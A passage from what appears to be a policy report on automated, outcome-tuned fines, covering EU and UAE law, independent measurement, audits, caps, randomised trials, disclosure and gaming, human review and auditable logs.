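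*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the conduct lasted from 2018 to 2022 and that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at these decisions first. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how the system worked.

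Uber has appealed. According to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026), the company says it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one of the two grounds, so it doesn't show how many people the system affected. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate. The GDPR caps such fines at 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, and this one came to about 1.85 per cent, so the amount depends partly on the offender's size, much as Bentham wanted.

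A human reviewer who approves everything may not be enough to satisfy Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Even real human judgement doesn't guarantee that a decision is lawful. Australia's officers made a real judgement about each excuse, but the cancellations were unlawful because the process left out a different judgement that the law required.

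### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for the people who build and use such systems. Since February 2025 it has banned software that uses only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. It has also banned some forms of social scoring, including scores that lead to treatment out of proportion to a person's behaviour.

Other systems are legal but "high-risk". These include software that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, software that police use to assess a person's risk of reoffending, and software that helps judges interpret facts and apply the law. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system, assign competent staff to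 oversee it, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, the developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. The drafters seem to have had in mind feedback loops in which, for example, a system sends police to a district, records more offences there and then rates its residents as more likely to reoffend.

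The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in benefits, law enforcement and justice. Systems already in use by then are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Act also has gaps in how it covers tuned penalties. Its definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so Australia's ladder would probably fall outside it, despite the harm it did. A formula penalty that relies on a statistical model is borderline. A learning regulator would count as AI, but the high-risk list deals mostly with decisions about individuals and doesn't mention software that sets one fine for everybody. The preamble also doesn't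 count tax authorities' administrative proceedings as law enforcement for this purpose. So a city could perhaps let software choose its speeding fines without triggering the high-risk duties, but a welfare office would trigger them if it used similar software to cut one person's benefits.

### The decree-law in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates, which is also building the regulatory intelligence system described earlier, took a broader approach in a federal decree-law announced in December 2026. The decree-law lets federal bodies use AI to carry out their functions and make decisions without each law having to be amended. According to Al Amir, AI may not exercise discretionary powers but may still analyse and recommend, and its use does not transfer any legal power away from the public body.

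Federal bodies must classify the risks of each system before and during its use, and provide human oversight in proportion to those risks and to the system's autonomy. They must tell people when AI has played a substantive role in preparing a decision with legal consequences for them. People keep their existing rights to object, request a review and challenge the decision. The Cabinet will issue more detailed regulations, so it is too early to know how much oversight a particular penalty will need.

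The effect of such a rule will depend largely on what counts as discretion. Choosing a fine between 500 and 5,000 dirhams plainly requires discretion, so an official would have to do it. Applying a fixed fine for a fixed offence does not seem to require discretion, which would leave room for automatic ladders. Under a rule like this, Australia's system could lawfully have cancelled payments automatically up to and including 7 April 2022 but not after that, and someone would still have had to notice that the word had changed.

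## Designing and overseeing penalties tuned to outcomes

When drivers in the example city fitted plate covers, the cameras recorded no speeding, although about 70 per cent of drivers were still speeding. Changing the adjustment rule would not have revealed this, because the rule used only the cameras' count, so the city needed to measure speeding from another source.

### A count the software never sees

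Suppose the city auditor sends two people with a speed gun to randomly chosen roads at randomly chosen hours. They time 400 cars and find 280 of them speeding, or 70 per cent. For a share *s* among *n* drivers, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n),

which is 4.5 percentage points here. If the cameras catch one speeder in five, they should have recorded about 14 per cent of drivers. They recorded none, and chance can't explain a gap that large.

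The survey also shows when the count has fallen because of fewer patrols or a broken camera. It stays reliable only if nobody gains from its result. If the city used that result in the adjustment rule or tied a manager's bonus to it, somebody would have a reason to survey quiet roads. The people who set the fine should therefore not choose the survey sites.

Independent measurement can uncover misreporting. Local officials in China used to report air pollution in their own cities, and their careers depended partly on the figures. The central government then installed monitors that sent it readings automatically. Michael Greenstone and colleagues compared the days just before and after each city's switch, and in a 2022 paper they reported that recorded levels of coarse particles rose by 35 per cent at once and stayed higher. Officials had presumably been underreporting pollution before the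 switch.

A small survey can miss slow drift. The margin of error for the difference between two surveys of 400 drivers is about 6.4 points, so a fall from 70 to 65 per cent could be due to chance. Surveying 1,600 drivers each time would halve the margin. Speeding is only a proxy for danger, so the city would also want hospital records of road injuries. However, serious injuries in one city may be too rare to show a trend within a year.

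### Auditors who are paid by someone else

An audit checks individual records, and its reliability depends on who pays the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting factories to hire private auditors. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but independent tests showed that 59 per cent did. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half the plants, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their tests. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

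Even a light audit can detect widespread falsification. If officials have falsified 100 tickets and an auditor checks a random 3 per cent of all tickets, the chance of picking at least one false ticket is

1 − 0.97^100,

or about 95 per cent. But an auditor who starts from the tickets can't find an offence that never produced one. Southern Water's staff prevented samples from being taken, so its surviving records looked fine. An auditor therefore has to start from an outside list, such as cars on the road or days when a treatment works should have been running.

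People also adapt to audits. In an experiment with more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads, the economist Benjamin Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4 per cent to certainty. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what they had cost. The share of money that went missing fell by about eight percentage points, but village officials gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives.

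### Several measures at once

Using several measures protects goals that a single measure would leave out. Manheim calls this diversification and argues that even a rough measure of a neglected goal reduces the pressure to sacrifice it. A city could track injuries, roadside speeds and traffic on side streets as well as tickets.

Adding more measures helps little if the same trick defeats all of them. Manheim's example is a school system that adds tests in more subjects when pupils are cheating on tests. Red-light cameras would add nothing in the example city, because a plate cover defeats them too. Manheim suggests that designers imagine how people would game a metric before introducing it. The city would probably have learned about plate covers if it had asked a few drivers.

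More measures also produce more false alarms. If each of five independent measures has a 5 per cent chance of looking bad by luck, at least one will look bad in about 23 per cent of quarters. Combining the measures into a single score would hide this, but the council would have to choose weights, and a large fall in tickets could then outweigh a rise in injuries. It may be safer to raise the fine only when the main count is too high and no other measure has clearly worsened.

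### Caps, floors and small steps

A legislated cap stops a fine from rising without limit when drivers don't respond to it, and a floor stops it from collapsing when the data fail. A limit on each change reduces the swings. In the plate-cover example, where drivers cover their plates to defeat the cameras once the fine passes 150 dollars, the council could have set a floor of 100 dollars, a cap of 200 and a maximum change of 20 dollars a quarter.

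| Quarter | Fine without limits | Fine with limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $140 | $120 |
| 3 | $164 | $140 |
| 4 | $44 | $160 |
| 5 | $106 | $140 |
| 6 | $144 | $160 |

With the limits, the fine eventually alternates between 140 and 160 dollars. Drivers caught six months apart pay similar amounts, which is fairer, but drivers still fit the covers whenever the fine reaches 160 dollars. The limits contain the damage from a bad measurement, but they may also make the problem harder to notice, because a fine that barely moves looks like a sign that the system is working.

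Software that minimises violations will usually choose the highest fine allowed, so the council effectively sets the fine when it sets the cap. Manheim describes a similar case in which airlines began to treat a limit on crews' working hours as a target, possibly leaving crews more overworked than before. The council should therefore choose a cap it would be willing to charge everyone. Each offence should have its own cap, so that the fine for minor speeding can't rise to match the fine for dangerous speeding.

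Some adjustment rules avoid gaming by using a number that offenders can't influence. Under a 2015 law, for example, US federal agencies raise many civil penalties each year in line with consumer prices. The law limited the first increase, which made up for years when penalties had lagged behind inflation, to 150 per cent. However, the price index doesn't measure whether the penalties work.

### Trials before anyone takes credit

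A higher fine can seem to have worked when an ordinary quarter has simply followed a bad one. A randomised trial prevents this mistake by comparing places that differ only by chance. The city could draw lots to choose which districts get the higher fine first, and compare them with the others over the same months, so that weather and traffic affect both groups equally.

In the original speeding example, raising the fine from 100 to 120 dollars lowers the share of drivers who speed from 80 to 76 per cent. A roadside survey would need about 1,700 drivers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this drop. The cameras would need about 32,000 in each group because they catch only a fifth of speeders. These figures are correct only if drivers behave independently, but drivers in one district tend to behave alike, so a trial that randomises whole districts needs more drivers and,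 above all, enough districts.

People charged the higher fine might fairly object that a lottery decided who pays it. The city can reduce the unfairness by staggering the change, so that every district has the same fine within a year and chance decides only the order. It can also randomise leniency, as the Oklahoma researchers did with court debts. A trial's results can still be misleading if drivers in one district hear about the fine in another, or if the trial ends before drivers find a way round the fine.

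### Expiry dates and a fixed fallback

Even a well-designed system can become unsuitable when conditions change. Manheim recommends setting in advance a date for routine review and the events that would trigger an earlier one. Review alone is a weak safeguard for a penalty, because the system keeps running until somebody acts. With an expiry date, the fine returns to a fixed amount in the statute unless the council renews the schedule.

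The same fallback could apply immediately if the roadside survey and camera results differ by more than chance would explain, if data arrive late, or if the fine reaches its cap. An amendment to the underlying law should also stop the software until a lawyer has checked it against the new law, a safeguard Australia lacked in 2022.

California has used several of these safeguards together. A 2023 law lets six cities try speed cameras until January 2032 at the latest, with fines fixed by statute and reduced for people on low incomes. A city must stop using a camera on a street if speeding there has not improved enough within 18 months, unless it alters the road to slow traffic. This condition is sensible, but if a city judged improvement only by the cameras' own records, drivers who covered their plates could make speeding appear to fall.

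Expiry dates fail when legislators renew rules out of habit. Sixteen surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act, which the US Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress later made fourteen of them permanent. Going back to the old fine may not restore the old behaviour either, as the day-care centres in Haifa found, but it still stops a faulty rule from making things worse while people investigate.

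### What an authority may keep secret

Manheim discusses four ways to make a metric harder to game: secrecy, randomisation, diversification and choosing the metric after the fact. His discussion covers metrics in general, including those for employees and researchers, who have no general right to know the scoring method in advance. People who face a legal penalty, however, usually have a right to know what it is. With each technique, whether the authority violates that right depends on what it hides.

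| Technique | Leaves the penalty knowable | Conflicts with notice |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Hiding when and where the survey takes place | Hiding the size of the fine |
| Randomisation | Moving cameras between sites by lottery | Drawing each driver's fine by lot after the offence |
| Diversification | Judging a published fine by several measures | Basing each fine on so many factors that nobody can calculate it |
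| Choosing afterwards | Picking the measure that will judge last year's fines | Setting last quarter's fines this quarter |

Keeping a metric secret and choosing one after the fact both have drawbacks. Secret metrics tend to leak or become guessable as people see who gets penalised, so Manheim considers them most useful when they are used once and then replaced. Choosing a measure after the fact lets officials pick whichever one makes them look best. To prevent this, he suggests publishing a list of possible measures beforehand and letting an uninvolved third party choose, or committing in advance to a random draw.

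Making decisions partly random can also make them more accurate, because people gain less from faking a characteristic that may not help them. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of research on decisions that people try to influence, describes a result by Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg that the most accurate rule may have to be partly random. The survey warns that such rules can be legally problematic. If two drivers did the same thing on the same road and a lottery decided which of them paid a penalty, they would have good reason to complain.

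### Whether disclosure helps people cheat

Authorities often refuse to publish how their software works because people might use the information to cheat. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, describe four ways to game an algorithm. People can avoid being assessed, change their conduct, falsify the data (for instance, by strapping a fitness tracker to a dog) or flood the system with misleading cases.

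One of their examples is a set of American police guidelines for spotting drug couriers on motorways, which told officers to look for a key ring with a single key, fast-food bags and an air freshener. A drug ring that learns the list can add keys and clean the car, or could even pay a petrol station to give air fresheners to innocent drivers. Police can respond by changing the list, watching bridges that couriers can't avoid or using dogs that smell the drugs. US constitutional law limits two other responses, since officers generally have to explain their suspicions and can't stop individual cars at random.

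Bambauer and Zarsky point out that gaming gives people some control over how others judge them, but often makes decisions less accurate and usually favours people with money and education. They don't conclude that secrecy is best, though. Secrecy also has unequal effects, because major drug operators know more than innocent travellers about where the police wait.

The first argument for more openness is that gaming is usually hard. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that disclosure does harm only under fairly narrow conditions: the measure must be a loose proxy for what the authority cares about, people must be able to change the characteristic it uses and find it worthwhile to do so, and the change must not make them more deserving of the better result. Because of the third condition, someone who starts paying on time after learning that lenders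 reward prompt payment is not gaming the measure.

Cofone and Strandburg also argue that authorities should generally disclose the outcome a system predicts. A prisoner can't change the fact that a parole system uses re-arrest as a proxy for violent crime, but disclosure lets the prisoner and the public argue about whether it should do so. They accept that avoidance works where enforcement is patchy, as with drink-driving checkpoints and cameras linked to radar detectors.

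Their conditions are met in some parts of the speeding system but not in others. A driver who knows where a camera is can brake for it, which meets every condition. But publishing the target and the step size gives a driver almost nothing to exploit, because one person's speed barely affects a citywide count. A hospital or a water company has more to exploit, because it produces much of the data behind its own penalty and can calculate how much each missing case would change that penalty. The risk from publishing a formula therefore grows with the share of the count that one offender controls.

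Experiments confirm that people game automated systems, at least when doing so takes little effort. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones and offered them up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if it predicted, for example, that they had a high income. When participants learned how the app made its predictions, the performance of standard models fell by 23 per cent on average.

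The researchers then built a model that anticipated the cheating. They had paid people to change particular habits, which showed how hard each one was to fake. For example, outgoing calls were easier to fake than incoming ones. The new model took this difficulty into account, and disclosure reduced its performance by only about 8 per cent. Cities can also make their measures harder to fake. Average-speed cameras time a car between two points, so braking at each camera is useless. A 2016 study for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, found that fatal and serious collisions fell by about 36 per cent where these cameras were installed, after allowing for trends and regression to the mean.

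Keeping a rule secret may even backfire. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model an authority that hides its current rule from people who know its past rules. These people guess the current rule from a weighted average of the old ones and change their behaviour to suit the guess. A person who can see that no change will help may as well do nothing, so the authority observes their true characteristics. Someone relying on an outdated guess may change anyway, which makes different kinds of people look alike, so the authority learns less from each mistake it makes.

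In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much weight people still give to older rules, so a γ of 0.9 means ten times as many mistakes. In other cases the factor is the number of different true situations that people can make look the same. These are theorems about the worst possible sequence of people, so they don't predict what a typical authority would lose. The Kenyan results, in which secrecy helped, are better evidence of ordinary behaviour, but they involved small rewards and a rule that participants had never seen. A penalty that stays in force for years gives people much longer to work out the rule.

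In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) treat authorities as agents of the public who may keep a system secret to hide its bias or carelessness. They want authorities to begin by publishing the system's rates of false positives and false negatives and how its decisions are distributed across groups. Nobody can use these figures to cheat. If one group suffered many more errors, the authority would have to justify the pattern or disclose more.

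This would have exposed Michigan's fraud software if somebody had checked a random sample of its accusations. If an authority says it doesn't know its error rate, Cofone and Strandburg treat that as a warning, and they would make the figures a condition of using the system. They also reject most claims of trade secrecy for custom-built public software, because the government has already paid for the innovation through its contract.

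The timing of disclosure matters as well as its content. In the model by Che and colleagues, potential offenders who saw recent detection data could work out when monitoring was likely to drop. A city can publish its formula and fines immediately and release the detailed camera and patrol data some months later.

### Officials who approve what the software proposes

Human approval is supposed to catch unlawful or absurd proposals, but it can be little more than a formality. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. That rate alone doesn't prove the clerks were careless, because a perfect system would also need no corrections.

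Staff answering a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a risk score for each case, and for a time the software miscalculated some scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. The staff could compare the score with what the caller said and with the family's records.

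Studies of judges are less encouraging. In a 2023 study of bail decisions, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendation, while the other 10 per cent did better. Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. In 2024, Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and found that showing judges a risk assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of their decisions on cash bail.

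Human review therefore seems to work best when the reviewer has relevant information that the software lacks. An official who approves a new citywide fine has no caller to listen to. If the screen shows only the cameras' count, the official will probably agree with the software, because both rely on the same number. The independent survey, recent appeals and the likely effect on poorer drivers should appear next to the proposal.

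Reviewers also need time, though perhaps less than governments assume. Michigan later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that its computer had made alone over roughly 22 months, about 1,800 a month. If each check took half an hour, about six full-time staff could have checked them in advance.

An authority can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting wrong penalties among the real ones, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. If a reviewer approves 40 of 50 planted penalties, the approval step catches a fifth of such errors. The planted cases must use invented people so that no real person receives a bill, and they should vary, or reviewers will learn to spot them.

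### What successful appeals reveal

Appeals correct individual mistakes, and a change in how often they succeed can show that the system has drifted. Suppose the city issues 1,000 fines a month, 20 drivers appeal and 5 usually win. One month, 12 of the 20 win. If the true success rate were still 25 per cent, 12 or more wins would occur about once in a thousand months. The city should then look for a common cause, such as a faulty camera or a misread change in the law, and check similar fines that nobody appealed.

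The number of appeals alone is a poor measure of whether penalties are correct. In Michigan, many people accused by computer never saw the notice, and others may lack the time or confidence to object. A low appeal rate can therefore reflect poor notices rather than correct fines. Reviewing a random sample of uncontested penalties each month would help distinguish the two.

Authorities can also ignore faults found on appeal. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that the income averaging behind Robodebt could not prove that a person owed money. The department did not appeal to a higher court, where a ruling would have been public and binding. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at Carney's level, and the government went on raising debts by averaging until November 2019. A public list of the reasons for successful appeals, with names removed,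 would have let other claimants and their lawyers see the pattern. The law could also require an authority to either challenge such a ruling or apply it to everyone in the same position.

### A log that outsiders can check

France already gives people some of the information they need to check an automated decision. Under rules that followed a 2016 law, a public body must tell anyone who asks how much an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, what data it used and where the data came from, and how it weighted the factors in their case. In a 2018 ruling that bears directly on learning regulators, the Constitutional Council barred public bodies from basing an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval.

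To reproduce a penalty, an outsider also needs the history of the schedule. In the plate-cover example without limits, the log entry for the third quarter would show a previous fine of 140 dollars, a recorded share of 14.4 per cent, a target of 12 per cent and a step of 10 dollars per point. Anyone could then confirm that

140 + 10 × (14.4 − 12) = 164.

The entry would also need the legal limits in force, the date the new fine took effect, the software version, and the name of the official who approved it. To check the 14.4 per cent, the outsider needs the count from each camera, the hours it operated, the total traffic, and every cancelled or corrected ticket, with the reason. Corrections should appear as new entries and leave the old ones visible. Individual drivers need a private record of their speed, the time and place, and the schedule that applied.

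Outsiders use such information when it exists, as the readmit package for Medicare's penalties shows. A learning regulator is harder to check, because retraining it on the same data may produce slightly different fines. The city would have to keep a copy of the trained system for each quarter, along with its training data and any random seeds.

Some of this material is too sensitive to publish, but auditors can still examine it. Cofone and Strandburg propose giving different information to different audiences, and note that auditors need the code and data to reproduce results. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues suggested a way to show the public that the auditors have seen the real system. Before the quarter begins, the city publishes a short digital fingerprint calculated from its files. Changing even one number in the files would change the fingerprint, so the auditors can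 later confirm that nobody has altered the files.

A log shows whether the city followed its own rule, but the city may have applied the rule correctly to bad data. When the plate covers reduced the cameras' count to zero, the rule cut the fine from 164 dollars to 44, and an inspector would find no error in the calculation. The log should therefore list the roadside survey results next to the cameras' count, so that a reader who checks the arithmetic also sees that 70 per cent of drivers were speeding.
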